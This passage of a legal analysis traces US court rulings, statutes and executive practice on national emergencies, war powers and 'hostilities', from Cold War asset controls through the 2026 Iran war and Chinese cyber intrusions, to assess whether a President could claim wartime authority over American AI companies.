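People who lost money under these controls argued that the emergency had expired. Juan Sardino, a Cuban living in Havana, had about $7,000 in a New York savings account from a life insurance policy on his son, who had died in New York. The bank would not send him the money without a license, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York refused to issue one because such transfers were inconsistent with American policy towards Cuba.

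In *Sardino v. Federal Reserve Bank of New York* (1966), Judge Henry Friendly ruled for the government. He pointed out that presidents had never revoked the 1950 declaration and had reaffirmed it several times, most recently in 1962. He wrote that courts would not review a decision "so peculiarly within the province of the chief executive", and that with thousands of American troops in action, it could hardly be doubted that an emergency existed. Sardino also argued that the emergency clause covered only economic crises, since Congress had added it in 1933. Friendly answered that its wording was broader. Roosevelt had used the clause in 1940 to freeze Norwegian and Danish assets after Germany invaded those countries, and Congress had promptly ratified the freeze.

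The harder question was whether the government had taken Sardino's property without due process. Its lawyers argued that the Constitution gives no rights to foreigners living abroad. Friendly called this "so patently erroneous" in a case about property in the United States that he was surprised they had made the argument. He accepted that Sardino had been deprived of his property, because Sardino might die before he could use it. But he held that the government could reasonably respond to what Cuba had done, including its seizure of American property and its support for subversion across the hemisphere. Although there was no formal war with Cuba, he wrote, "only in a technical sense are we at peace", and he described hard currency as a weapon in the struggle with communism.

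In both remarks, Friendly was explaining why it was not arbitrary to use a power that Congress had already granted. He had begun with the statute, whose authority for the regulations he thought "plain enough", and he did not suggest that a near-war gave the President any power of his own. A lawyer defending emergency action over AI would want to quote both remarks with computer chips in place of hard currency, but Friendly's reasoning would still depend on a statute that granted the power.

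Four years later an American citizen made the same complaint. He was a Quaker who wanted to send $2,000 to a Canadian Quaker organization for medical supplies for civilians in North and South Vietnam. The Treasury refused him a license and blocked a later check for $25. He argued, among other things, that Truman's emergency had become "stale". Judge Gerhard Gesell (1970), in *Welch v. Kennedy*, rejected the argument in a few lines. He wrote that three presidents had reaffirmed the declaration, and that if the current emergency did not justify using the act, "it is for Congress to speak."

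The Quaker's case shows how far a power over foreign property can extend, since the money was his own and he wanted to give it to a charity in an allied country. In another case, customs officers held publications that Americans had ordered from mainland China and North Vietnam. The Second Circuit accepted this limit on their reading as incidental to keeping dollars from hostile countries. An AI company with foreign customers, investors or suppliers could have been subject to the same kind of control.

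In *Real v. Simon* (1975, text on Justia), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit ruled that the Treasury had to grant an unrestricted license to the owners of a blocked securities account. But the court agreed with the government that the emergency had continued since 1950 and that the Cuban regulations were lawful under the act.

In practice, judges did not ask whether the rivalry was serious enough to be an emergency. A President who declared one over Chinese AI could have expected similar deference. But the powers he gained would have depended on the statute, and section 5(b) did not let him take over a purely American company's factories or inventions. Judges deferred on whether an emergency existed, which tells us little about what a President may do without a statute.

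### War powers after the shooting stops

The Supreme Court also had to decide how long the powers of a declared war last. Congress extended federal rent control in the summer of 1947, almost two years after Japan surrendered. The day after the new act took effect, a Cleveland landlord demanded increases of 40 and 60 percent. A trial judge ruled for the landlord, reasoning that the war power had ended when Truman proclaimed the end of hostilities on 31 December 1946.

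The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Woods v. Cloyd Miller Co.* (1948). Justice Douglas, writing for the majority, held that Congress could use its war power to address a housing shortage of which the war was "a direct and immediate cause". Builders had put up few homes during the war because materials went to military projects, and millions of veterans had then come home at once. Douglas acknowledged that a modern war can affect an economy for years, and that a power to treat all of those effects could override the other limits on Congress. But he said courts could still review whether Congress had used the power properly.

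Justice Jackson agreed with the result but was more worried about the government's argument. He called the war power the most dangerous power to free government, because officials invoke it in haste and judges interpret it under the same passions as everyone else. He wanted courts to be especially careful when the government used it on people's liberty or property in ways that affected the war only indirectly. He also rejected the idea that war powers last as long as a war's consequences, since they would then be "as permanent as the war debts". He voted to uphold rent control because he thought the war with Germany and Japan was not really over, since American armies were still abroad and there were no peace treaties.

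In *Wood v. Miller*, their casebook edition of the ruling, Gillman, Graber and Whittington (2013) ask whether Congress could have invoked the war power during the Cold War. Justice Douglas's reasoning would have given Congress little help, because it covered only problems caused by an actual war. Congress seldom needed to rely on the war power, since it could also tax, spend, regulate commerce and provide for the armed forces. A President acting alone has none of those powers. The rent case therefore offers such a President little support, even though the Court cited the "war power" in ruling for the government.

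Four months later, in *Ludecke v. Watkins* (1948), the U.S. Supreme Court let the President himself keep using a wartime power after the fighting had ended. Ludecke, a German and former Nazi Party member who had escaped from a concentration camp, was arrested the day after Pearl Harbor. In January 1946 the Attorney General ordered him removed from the country under the 1798 law on enemy nationals, which applied during a "declared war". Ludecke argued that the power had ended with the fighting. Justice Frankfurter disagreed, writing that "[w]ar does not cease with a cease-fire order." He reasoned that ending a war is a political act, done by treaty, legislation or proclamation. He left open whether a court could ever find that a war "merely formally kept alive" had in fact ended, calling the question too grave to formulate unless a case required it. The vote was 5–4, according to Ballotpedia's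 *Ludecke v. Watkins, District Director of Immigration*.

On 10 May 1948 Truman took control of the railroads, which faced a strike, under a 1916 statute that let the President take over transportation systems "in time of war". Fighting had ended nearly three years earlier, but the Second World War was not legally over. Frankfurter mentions the seizure in a footnote to his opinion in the steel case. If a similar statute had covered steel mills in 1952, the Court might well have decided that case differently.

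Rent control, Ludecke's removal and the railroad seizure all depended on wars that Congress had declared in December 1941. In these cases, judges let war powers continue long after the fighting stopped, but they did not let any war power begin without a war.

### Nuclear materials and Sputnik

The atomic bomb is the obvious comparison for people who think AI could decide the balance of power. The army had built it in wartime secrecy, and by the autumn of 1945 the government had to decide who would control the technology in peacetime. Truman asked Congress for a law, and Congress spent most of a year arguing over whether civilians or the military should be in charge. It then passed the Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946.

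The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, the owner of all fissionable material in the country (the uranium and plutonium usable in bombs and reactors) and of nearly all the plants that produced it. Private inventors could no longer patent atomic weapons. Information about making weapons or producing the material was secret from the moment it existed, even if a private scientist had discovered it. The act provided compensation for people whose property the commission took. In 1954 Congress relaxed the monopoly and let private companies run reactors under license, and in 1964 it allowed them to own nuclear fuel.

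A government that wanted full control of advanced AI could use the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as a template, with AI models and chips in place of plutonium. But in 1946 the government already owned most of what the act covered, because it had paid for and built the wartime program. Private companies built today's leading AI systems, so public ownership would mean taking much more private property and paying for it. That makes legislation more necessary, since only Congress can provide the money.

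In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and many Americans concluded that they were losing a technological race. The government again responded through Congress, which created NASA, a civilian space agency, in July 1958 and passed the National Defense Education Act in September. The act paid for student loans, graduate fellowships and better teaching of science and languages. Congress described the situation in the act as an emergency, which justified the education spending but gave President Eisenhower no authority over any company. The government got its rockets largely by buying them from manufacturers under contract.

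This record does not prove that presidents had no inherent power over strategic technology. A President who gets a statute has no reason to claim that he could have acted without one, and no court had to decide what Truman could have done if Congress had refused to act on nuclear materials. A future President could argue that his predecessors chose to work with Congress when they had time, and that an AI race measured in months would leave him none.

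Still, past practice carries some weight in these disputes. In the steel case, Frankfurter found too few seizures without statutes to support Truman, and there are probably even fewer examples of a Cold War president taking over a technology on his own authority because a rival was catching up. Those presidents relied on statutes and appropriations even against a rival with thousands of nuclear warheads. Congress's long record of legislating on such technologies would also help a company argue that a President who bypassed Congress was acting against Congress's will, although a judge who shared Vinson's view of the Cold War might allow the President more latitude.

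### The count of 470 and the reforms

Congress began to reconsider its part in the standing emergency during the Vietnam War. In 1971 Senator Charles Mathias proposed studying the effects of ending the 1950 emergency, the only one then known to be in force. The committee that he and Senator Frank Church later led found three more still in force: Roosevelt's banking emergency of 1933 and two that Nixon had declared, over a postal strike in 1970 and an international monetary crisis in 1971.

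No one in the government had a complete list of the powers these declarations made available. The final report of the renamed Senate Special Committee on National Emergencies and Delegated Emergency Powers (1976) describes how its staff searched the United States Code for them. They used an Air Force computer system in Colorado to find terms such as "national emergency", "war" and "invasion", then sorted several thousand results by hand. The 470 provisions they identified together let a President seize property, control production, take over transport and communications, and restrict travel. In 1939 the Attorney General had listed 99 emergency or wartime grants, although he may have counted them differently.

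In its 1973 paper, the committee said that presidents could not be justly charged with usurping these powers, because Congress had given the powers away through ordinary laws, often with little debate. The senators turned to Jackson's opinion in the steel case for a solution. Jackson had suspected that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies", but he approved of Congress preparing specific ones in advance, for a President to use in a war or after proclaiming an emergency. People could then read the statute and know the limits of the power.

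The Senate passed the committee's bill without dissent in October 1974. The House was occupied with Nixon's impeachment inquiry and did not pass its version until September 1975, by 388 votes to 5. President Ford signed the National Emergencies Act on 14 September 1976. It let the President keep declaring emergencies but required him to notify Congress immediately and publish each declaration. An emergency would end after a year unless he renewed it, and Congress was to consider every six months whether to end it sooner. Congress did not define "emergency", so the act does not require fighting or even a foreign threat.

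The senators also anticipated attempts to get around the act. In their final report, they wrote that Congress would not accept a claim that an emergency was too severe for it to review, and warned that a future administration might replace the term "national emergency" with another name. A President who claimed special powers because of an "AGI race" without declaring an emergency under the act would be doing roughly what they warned against.

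The 1976 act ended the powers that rested on the four old emergencies, but only after two years, because many agencies depended on them and needed time to seek permanent laws. It also exempted section 5(b) of the Trading with the Enemy Act, the power that presidents had used most. In December 1977, Congress limited new uses of section 5(b) to wartime and passed IEEPA for peacetime emergencies. IEEPA gave presidents similar powers over foreign transactions, but not the old authority to take ownership of foreign property or control purely domestic dealings.

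Congress let the President continue embargoes already in place without declaring a new emergency, according to Justia's summary of a later Supreme Court case about travel to Cuba. The Cuban embargo therefore continued under the 1917 act after Truman's emergency lost its legal effect in September 1978.

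## What counts as hostilities: Libya, the boat strikes and the Iran war

In November 1973, Congress passed the War Powers Resolution over President Nixon's veto. American troops had fought long undeclared wars in Korea and Vietnam, and Congress wanted to limit how long a President could fight without its approval. The law's central term is "hostilities", which Congress did not define. Presidents of both parties have since argued that bombing campaigns and naval operations were not hostilities. A President who claimed wartime power over an AI company would have to argue the opposite, that a rivalry without any shooting was a kind of war.

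### How the War Powers Resolution works

In the War Powers Resolution, Congress listed when it thought a President could send forces into hostilities: after a declaration of war, under a specific statute, or in "a national emergency created by attack" on the United States, its territories or its armed forces. The executive branch has never accepted this list as complete. In April 1975 Antonin Scalia headed the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), the Justice Department office whose opinions state the executive branch's view of the law. He advised that President Ford could send troops to evacuate people from South Vietnam, though he admitted that the list would rule this out. He relied on a later section of the Resolution, in which Congress disclaimed any intent to narrow the President's constitutional powers.

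In *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days*, Scott Anderson (2026) explains the law's reporting requirement and its deadline for ending military action. If a President sends forces into hostilities without Congress's authorization, or into a situation where the circumstances clearly indicate "imminent involvement in hostilities", he must report to Congress within 48 hours. He must end the use of force within 60 days of filing that report, or of the date it was due if that is earlier, unless Congress has declared war or authorized the use of force. He can extend the deadline by up to 30 days if he certifies that the troops need the time to withdraw safely.

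A president must also report when he sends combat-equipped forces into another country or substantially enlarges a force already there, but those reports do not start the 60 days. Some presidents have therefore left it unclear which kind of report they were filing. Since 2023, presidents have also had to report any incident in which American forces take part in an attack, even in self-defense.

As ABC News (2026) explained, the 60 days give lawmakers time to decide what to do about a use of force they have not approved. The period does not authorize that force, and if Congress does nothing, the President is supposed to stop.

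Section 5(c) also let Congress end a war sooner by passing a concurrent resolution ordering the President to withdraw. Such a resolution needs both chambers but not his signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* that Congress cannot bind the executive without giving the President a chance to veto, and most lawyers now consider section 5(c) unconstitutional. Congress then created a fast procedure for joint resolutions, which the President can veto. Opponents of a war therefore need two-thirds of both chambers to end it over his veto, even though the Constitution requires a majority to approve a war before it starts.

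A lot therefore depends on what "hostilities" means. In *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* (Just Security, 2026), Tess Bridgeman and Brian Finucane, two former government lawyers, quote the only explanation Congress left. The House Foreign Affairs Committee reported in 1973 that it had replaced "armed conflict" with "hostilities" because the new word was somewhat broader. It covered fighting, and also "a state of confrontation in which no shots have been fired" if there was a clear and present danger of armed conflict. Two years later, the State Department's Legal Adviser gave Congress a narrower definition, which required American units to be "actively engaged in exchanges of fire" with hostile forces. He defined imminent hostilities as a serious risk to American forces from hostile fire.

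Bridgeman and Finucane think it would be odd to prefer the executive branch's definition of "hostilities" to Congress's, since the executive tried to veto the law. That seems right, although they concede that Congress would have a much stronger case if it had put its definition in the statute.

The committee's phrase comes closer than the older cases to covering a rivalry without fighting. Under it, American warships facing a Chinese fleet off Taiwan could be in hostilities before anyone fired. But the statute applies when a President sends armed forces into such a confrontation, and a company training an AI model is not an armed force. Under this statute, a finding of hostilities would also impose a deadline on the President without giving him any new power.

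### The executive branch's test for war

The War Powers Resolution governs how long a President may fight, but whether he may start is a constitutional question. OLC answers it with a two-part test. The operation must serve an important national interest, and the expected nature, scope and duration of the fighting must not make it a "war in the constitutional sense", the executive branch's phrase for fighting large enough to need Congress's approval in advance.

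OLC applied the test to Libya in an opinion of 1 April 2011, about two weeks after American forces began striking Muammar Gaddafi's army. It identified two interests, the stability of the region and the credibility of the United Nations Security Council, which had authorized the use of force. On the second part, it concluded that the expected operation, a limited air campaign without ground troops, was not a war. It wrote that generally only "prolonged and substantial military engagements" would qualify as wars, typically ones that exposed American troops to significant risk for a substantial period.

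In December 2025, OLC applied the same test to a planned raid to capture Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. It treated the raid as military support for an arrest and concluded that it would not be a war in the constitutional sense. OLC relied on the government's assurance that nobody was planning a substantial and sustained campaign. In January 2026, American forces raided Caracas, seized Maduro and took him to New York to face criminal charges.

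The test excludes very little, because a President can nearly always name an important interest and his own officials forecast how long the fighting will last. It is also hard to reconcile with *Bas v. Tingy*, in which the justices called a limited naval conflict a war without asking how much risk it posed to sailors. But OLC's high threshold is a problem for anyone who wants to call an AI race a war. The race could easily satisfy the first part of the test, since few interests are more important than the balance of power with China. But it involves no military engagement and puts no troops at risk, so there would be nothing to assess under the second part.

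### Lebanon, the tanker escorts and Libya

The first serious dispute over "hostilities" concerned the more than 1,000 Marines President Reagan sent to Lebanon as peacekeepers, for what his administration called non-combat duties. Hostile fire killed and wounded some of them in August 1983, but the administration appeared to deny that they were in hostilities. Congress then passed a law declaring that the 60-day limit applied and authorizing the mission for another 18 months. Reagan signed it but questioned the declaration about the limit. In Executive Functions' *Trump’s Interpretation of the War Powers Resolution Is Wrong But Not Crazy*, Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor who led OLC under President George W. Bush, calls this a rare victory for Congress.

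In 1987 and 1988 the navy escorted American-flagged Kuwaiti oil tankers through the Persian Gulf and repeatedly fought Iranian forces. The Reagan administration reported the clashes to Congress one at a time and often added that it considered the incident closed. Each new clash started a new 60-day count, so a conflict that lasted at least ten months never reached the deadline. Finucane calls this "salami-slicing". The Obama and Biden administrations later used the same method for strikes on the Islamic State and on militias backed by Iran.

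In Washington, the United States treated those clashes with Iran as separate incidents, which avoided a deadline. But at the International Court of Justice, where it had to show that its use of force had been proportionate, its lawyers asked the judges to consider the whole recurring pattern of Iranian attacks, according to Just Security. Treating the clashes as a single pattern justified more force.

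Obama made a different argument about Libya in 2011. His administration had reported the air campaign to Congress in March, and the 60 days ran out in May while American aircraft were still dropping bombs. Harold Koh, the State Department's Legal Adviser, told senators that the operation no longer amounted to hostilities because it was limited in four ways:

- The mission was limited, because American forces were supporting a NATO operation under a Security Council resolution.
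- The exposure of American forces was limited, since there were no ground troops and Libya could not effectively threaten the aircraft.
- The risk of escalation was limited, again because there were no ground troops.
- The military means were limited to suppressing air defenses and to drone strikes on particular targets.

Koh called "hostilities" an ambiguous standard on which Congress had taken no fixed view, and he compared Libya with wars like Vietnam. He also told Congress that the administration was not challenging the resolution's constitutionality. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee disagreed with his reading of "hostilities" and approved language stating that the operation met that standard.

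Koh's argument depends too much on the other side's inability to shoot back. By its logic, a President could bomb a country for years without engaging in hostilities if the country's air defenses were poor enough. OLC disagreed with the position Obama adopted. It had decided in April that the Libyan campaign was not a war in the constitutional sense, so its lawyers evidently thought that fighting too small to count as a war could still count as hostilities.

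### The boat strikes

On 2 September 2025 American forces destroyed a boat in the Caribbean that the Trump administration accused of carrying drugs, and they later attacked many more there and in the eastern Pacific. That autumn the administration told Congress that the United States was in an armed conflict with the drug cartels. It needed this claim to defend killing the people aboard, because a government may attack enemy fighters on sight in an armed conflict but may not ordinarily kill suspected smugglers whom it could arrest.

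When the 60 days ran out in November, the administration claimed that the strikes were not hostilities. According to Just Security, a senior official told the Washington Post that the law had only ever applied to putting American service members in harm's way. Drones carried out most of the strikes, flying from ships too far away for the boats' crews to threaten.

The administration's position was therefore that the United States was in an armed conflict without hostilities. International law uses "armed conflict" to determine whom a soldier may kill, while the 1973 statute uses "hostilities" to determine how long the President may act alone. But the House committee had chosen "hostilities" because it was the broader term, so any armed conflict should also count as hostilities. Bridgeman and Finucane add that Trump had reported the 2 September strike under the War Powers Resolution, and the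 only reporting requirement that applied was the one for hostilities. The administration apparently treated the same kind of strike on the same kind of target as hostilities in September but not in November.

The boat strikes are probably the closest precedent for a President who wanted wartime authority without its limits. He claimed the legal benefit of a conflict but denied that the War Powers Resolution's deadline applied to him. Even so, his forces were killing people with missiles, and he claimed authority over foreigners at sea, not over any American business.

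### The Iran war and the ceasefire

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February 2026, without authorization from Congress. Trump reported the attack to Congress on 2 March, which made 1 May the 60-day deadline under the War Powers Resolution. Goldsmith considers the war the largest and most consequential unauthorized military action since Korea. By early May, it had killed 13 American service members and thousands of people in Iran, according to Just Security.

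Trump ordered a two-week ceasefire on 7 April and later extended it. But on 13 April the navy began a blockade of Iranian ports, and the Supreme Court had treated blockades as acts of war in the *Prize Cases*. On 19 April the destroyer *Spruance* fired into the engine room of an Iranian ship, the *Touska*, and Marines seized her.

Secretary Hegseth testified to senators on 30 April that, under the administration's theory, the 60-day clock "pauses or stops in a ceasefire", according to Sen. Kelly's office's *Letter to OLC* (2026). In a letter to Congress on 1 May, the day of the deadline, Trump took the position that the clock had stopped. Presidents usually avoid acknowledging that hostilities have begun, but he said that these had begun on 28 February and had "terminated" because there had been no exchange of fire since 7 April. He also warned that the threat from Iran "remains significant",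 as PBS's *Trump says deadline for Congress to approve Iran war doesn't apply* (2026) noted, and told an audience in Florida the same day that "we're in a war".

Thirty-six days passed between Trump's report and the ceasefire. If the ceasefire only paused the 60-day clock, he would have had 24 days left when fighting resumed, but if it terminated the hostilities, he would have had a new 60 days.

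On 4 May the navy began guiding commercial ships through the Strait of Hormuz, in an operation with 15,000 service members and more than 100 aircraft. American forces shot down Iranian drones and cruise missiles and destroyed six speedboats. Hegseth called the operation "separate and distinct" from the earlier campaign, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio called it defensive. The defensive label was legally useful because OLC had suggested in 1980 that strictly defensive action might not count as introducing forces into hostilities, and Biden's lawyers had relied on the idea during strikes on the Houthis in Yemen. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters on 5 May that Iran had attacked American forces more than ten times since the ceasefire, and he put these attacks below the threshold of major combat. Trump suspended the operation the next day.

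Goldsmith thought Trump's position was wrong but had a basis in earlier presidents' actions. Lebanon and Libya supported the idea that fighting can fall below the level of hostilities, and there was nominally less fighting with Iran on 7 April than in Libya at its deadline. The tanker escorts supported the idea that one set of hostilities can end and another begin. Goldsmith would have accepted the argument if a peace agreement had been followed by a withdrawal, and he thought the precedents might cover some genuine ceasefires.

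He rejected it for this one because the statute also covers imminent involvement in hostilities. The blockade, Trump's threats to bomb power plants and bridges, and the growing American force all made further fighting likely. Earlier presidents who divided a conflict into episodes had at least filed a separate report for each, but Trump had not done so for the blockade or the seizure of the *Touska*.

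Bridgeman and Finucane argued that the administration's claim failed even under the narrow 1975 definition, because the navy had fired on Iranian vessels after the ceasefire. Brookings' *The Iran War and the War Powers Resolution* (2026) summarizes a discussion in which Bridgeman argued that the clock had never stopped. She and Goldsmith disagree mostly about how much weight to give past practice. Goldsmith thinks Congress left "hostilities" vague on purpose, so half a century of self-serving readings carries some weight. Bridgeman and Finucane think the 1973 committee report made the meaning clear, and that earlier evasions do not excuse a new one.

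Anderson's criticism may be the most damaging because it relies on the executive branch's own long-standing definition of imminent hostilities as a serious risk from hostile fire. It is hard to argue that a ship blockading Iran did not face that risk. He also notes that presidents had generally used the episode argument only for clashes they could present as independent, without a clear expectation of more. Trump, however, was threatening to resume the war at any moment.

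Trump told reporters on 1 May that he did not think the law was constitutional, according to Semafor's *Trump seeks to deflate Iran authorization push* (2026), but he did not make that argument in his letter. OLC had accepted in 1980 that Congress could, as a general matter, impose a 60-day limit. Even this administration preferred a strained reading of the statute to openly defying it, and Goldsmith takes the omission of the constitutional argument from the letter as a sign that the law still has some force.

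### The votes in Congress and the second 60 days

The House voted on 3 June to direct Trump to withdraw American forces from hostilities with Iran. On 17 June Trump signed a 60-day memorandum of understanding with Iran while the two sides negotiated. The Senate approved the House's resolution 50–48 on 23 June. Zengerle (2026), in *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war*, reported that this was the first time both chambers had given a president such an order under the 1973 law.

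The war powers resolution was a concurrent resolution, so Trump could not veto it, and after *Chadha* it was probably not binding. The White House said it had "no significance", according to ABC News' *Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump* (2026). Representative Gregory Meeks, its sponsor, insisted that it was binding.

The resolution may still matter in court, because it helps put Trump in Jackson's category of weakest presidential power. At the Brookings session, before the June votes, Anderson suggested using concurrent resolutions to put Congress on record this way. If both chambers opposed a President's seizure of an AI company, they could do the same without the votes to override a veto.

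The truce broke down within three weeks. American strikes resumed on 7 July, after Trump accused Iran of attacking commercial ships. He notified Congress in a letter dated 10 July, which his administration regards as opening a new 60-day window, according to Zengerle's *Trump sends Congress formal notice that Iran conflict has resumed* (2026). On 13 July he announced that the blockade would resume. IANS's *Trump’s Iran war authority faces scrutiny* (2026) reported that senators from both parties asked whether he was getting around the law. The House passed another resolution that month, but the Senate rejected a similar one.

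Counting from July, the second 60 days ran out in early September, and Congress had still not authorized the war. The Senate rejected further resolutions by 49 votes to 50 on 24 September and by 48 to 51 on 19 November, two weeks after Republicans lost heavily in the midterm elections. The Jerusalem Post's *US Senate rejects resolution curbing Trump's Iran war powers* linked those losses largely to frustration with the war. The administration was still pursuing the war on 24 November, nearly nine months after the first strikes, according to *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War* (Anderson, 2026). Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress but will not have the votes to override a veto.

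Courts have never enforced the 60-day limit. Judges have dismissed lawsuits over it, sometimes because they saw a political question and sometimes because the people suing had no injury of their own. Anderson thinks the political question obstacle may have been weaker since 2012, when the Supreme Court held in *Zivotofsky v. Clinton* that courts must decide whether a President has violated a statute, even in foreign affairs. The people suing must still show an injury of their own. Individual members of Congress usually cannot sue over an injury to Congress as a whole, so soldiers whom the President sends to fight would probably be the best plaintiffs.

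### Narrow meanings abroad and a broad meaning at home

In all these disputes, presidents defined the terms narrowly, arguing that Libya and the Caracas raid were not "war" and that the boat strikes were not "hostilities". A President who claimed war powers over an AI company because of competition with China would need a very broad definition of "war", one that included rivalry without armed conflict.

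Officials have sometimes used both kinds of meaning at once. Bridgeman and the law professor Oona Hathaway accused the Trump administration of arguing that the United States had been in hostilities with Iran since 1979 but was not in hostilities during the ceasefire. The accusation is persuasive because the same officials used the same word about the same enemy.

It is harder to show that a narrow reading of the War Powers Resolution contradicts a broad reading of some other law, because different laws have different triggers. OLC, for example, thought that the fighting in Libya amounted to hostilities but not to a war. Even a 60-day count can differ from one law to another. In June 2026 government watchdogs began a legally required review of the Iran war and acknowledged that it had lasted more than 60 days. Administration officials still maintained that the hostilities had ended (Gardenswartz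 and Bull 2026, *Government watchdogs to review Iran war*).

The courts that heard the Korean insurance cases also interpreted "war" according to the purpose of each rule. A President's lawyers could argue that the 60-day limit protects troops from long unauthorized combat, while a statute on wartime production secures supplies, so they can read the two triggers differently without contradicting themselves. This argument works only if a statute exists and its trigger can plausibly be read more broadly.

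The inconsistency is much harder to explain when the two laws use nearly the same words. Since 2001, IEEPA has let a President confiscate certain foreign property when the country is "engaged in armed hostilities" or has been attacked. If a President told Congress that a bombing campaign was not hostilities and then used this clause to confiscate the target country's assets, he would have to claim that the same campaign involved armed hostilities but not hostilities. Even then, he could not use the clause against an American AI company, because it covers only foreign property.

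A President who relied on the Constitution alone would have a more serious problem. Suppose he claimed that competition with China was a war and that his power as commander in chief therefore covered AI companies. Under OLC's test, a war in the constitutional sense is one that a President needs Congress's approval to begin. If the competition is such a war, he should have gone to Congress first, and if it is not, he has no war on which to base the power. He would have to show that the competition counts as a war for the purpose of taking over a company but not for the purpose of requiring Congress's approval.

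His lawyers could reply that, under the *Prize Cases*, a war can exist without Congress's approval if someone else starts it. But that exception requires armed force, and China's progress in AI involves none.

They could also reply that earlier legal positions do not bind a President. OLC can withdraw an opinion, and a court need not follow one. That is true, but presidents rely heavily on past practice when they defend using force without Congress, and that practice includes decades of telling Congress that bombing was too limited to count as war. A judge who looked to past practice, as Frankfurter did in the steel case, would find presidents consistently arguing that war requires much more than rivalry.

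Presidents have kept their narrow readings of "hostilities" partly because almost nobody can challenge them in court. At the Brookings session, Finucane said the blockade of Iran could produce a new version of the *Prize Cases* if the government tried to condemn the ships it seized, which it had so far avoided doing. The owner of a seized ship has lost property and so can ask a judge whether there was a war. An AI company whose data centers the President had taken over would be in the same position, as the steel companies were in 1952, and could sue immediately.

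## Cyber conflict below the threshold of armed attack

Hackers working for the Chinese government have spent years inside the networks that run American power, water and transport systems. These intrusions are a standard example of cyber operations below the threshold of armed attack, meaning intrusions or disruptions whose effects are less severe than an armed attack's. A President who wanted to call the rivalry a war would probably cite the Chinese intrusions before any progress China had made in AI, because they are hostile acts inside the United States.

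### Volt Typhoon

American officials call the hackers Volt Typhoon. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) dates the campaign from mid-2021, when the group began breaking into infrastructure on the American mainland and on Guam, a Pacific island with large US bases. The campaign may be older, since by February 2024 the group had kept its access to some networks for at least five years, according to *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, an advisory from the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the FBI. The victims were mainly in communications, energy, transportation and water.

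The hackers usually get in through a flaw in a router, firewall or similar device at the edge of a network. They steal an administrator's password, use it to reach the server that manages user accounts, and copy its database of scrambled passwords to crack later. Then they look for a way from the office computers to the machines that control physical equipment. They mostly use tools already on the network, so defenders have little malicious software to find. After that they do almost nothing except come back for new passwords. In one case they probably copied the database from three servers over four years. In another they had reached one control system and could have reached a second. This access could let them overheat a server room or disrupt energy and water controls.

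The agencies concluded from this behavior, with high confidence, that the group was preparing for sabotage. In written testimony to Congress, Joyce (2024) contrasted Volt Typhoon with another Chinese group, which had conducted espionage against targets including the American ambassador to China and State Department staff shortly before the Secretary of State visited the country. Joyce wrote that the Volt Typhoon hackers "were not there to steal information" and had prepared to disrupt vital systems. TSA's *US and International Partners Publish Cybersecurity Advisory* (2024) described a wider Chinese shift in the same direction and warned of attacks that would physically endanger Americans and impede military readiness.

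Governments constantly spy on each other in peacetime without treating it as war, but preparing to cut off a city's water is harder to dismiss. However, officials inferred the Volt Typhoon hackers' purpose from their choice of targets and their silence, and the same access could also be used for spying. Steve Casapulla, then CISA's acting chief strategy officer, said "we still don't actually know" what the result will be, according to CyberScoop's *Feds still trying to crack Volt Typhoon hackers' intentions, goals*. He wondered whether the aim was to stop a few cranes at one port or to shut down cargo tracking at every port.

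Officials have also disagreed about how well the campaign has worked. HSToday's *Volt Typhoon Was 'Not Successful' at Persisting in Critical Infrastructure, NSA Says* reports that NSA and FBI officials described their success against some of the Chinese campaigns. That account looks optimistic now, because the security company Dragos later found that the group had continued to attack American utilities through 2025, according to The Record's *Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities*.

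In October 2026 Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the telecommunications company Lumen, described an operation it calls Silent Train, in which Volt Typhoon has reached its targets since late 2023 through chains of hijacked routers and other devices. The group can build a new chain in under two minutes. Kapko (2026) reported in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network* that the researchers have notified hundreds of victims, including defense contractors and water and energy organizations. According to unnamed sources in *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026), the intrusions also affected Energy Department facilities.

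None of these findings includes a blackout or a closed port. Officials fear that China would use its access in a major crisis or conflict, perhaps over Taiwan, so they are describing preparation for a war that has not begun. The intelligence agencies named Volt Typhoon in their 2025 threat assessment, which MeriTalk quoted, but BISI's *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment* points out that the agencies' 2026 edition did not mention it explicitly. A President who called the campaign a war would have to explain that omission.

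### What Congress has authorized

Congress has legislated on military hacking several times since 2011. In section 954 of the defense authorization act for 2012, it affirmed that, at the President's direction, the military "may conduct offensive operations in cyberspace" to defend the country, its allies and its interests. The section subjects these operations to the legal rules the military follows for physical weapons, including the law of armed conflict, and to the War Powers Resolution. Jensen (2014) points out in *Future War and the War Powers Resolution* that the reference to the Resolution achieves little. The President must comply with the Resolution when it applies, but section 954 does not settle whether hacking can trigger it.

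In 2015 Congress passed a provision on military cyber operations, which it expanded in 2018 and which is now section 394 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*. It directs the Secretary of Defense, now called the Secretary of War, to prepare for these operations and to conduct them when properly authorized. Congress affirmed that they can include operations "short of hostilities" and specified that "hostilities" has the same meaning as in the War Powers Resolution. The purposes it listed for such operations include deterrence and "preparation of the environment", a military term for work done ahead of a possible operation, such as gaining access to a network.

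That last purpose weakens the case for calling Volt Typhoon's intrusions an act of war. Getting into a rival's networks ahead of a crisis is roughly what the group has been doing, and Congress has accepted that such operations by the United States can fall short of hostilities. A President could answer that the Chinese hackers chose civilian water and power companies, which might make their conduct worse but does not make preparation the same as fighting.

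Section 1642 of the defense authorization act for 2019 applies if the President and the Secretary of Defense determine that Russia, China, North Korea or Iran is conducting "an active, systematic, and ongoing campaign of attacks" in cyberspace against the American government or people. They may then have the military's Cyber Command take "appropriate and proportional action in foreign cyberspace" to disrupt, defeat and deter the attacks.

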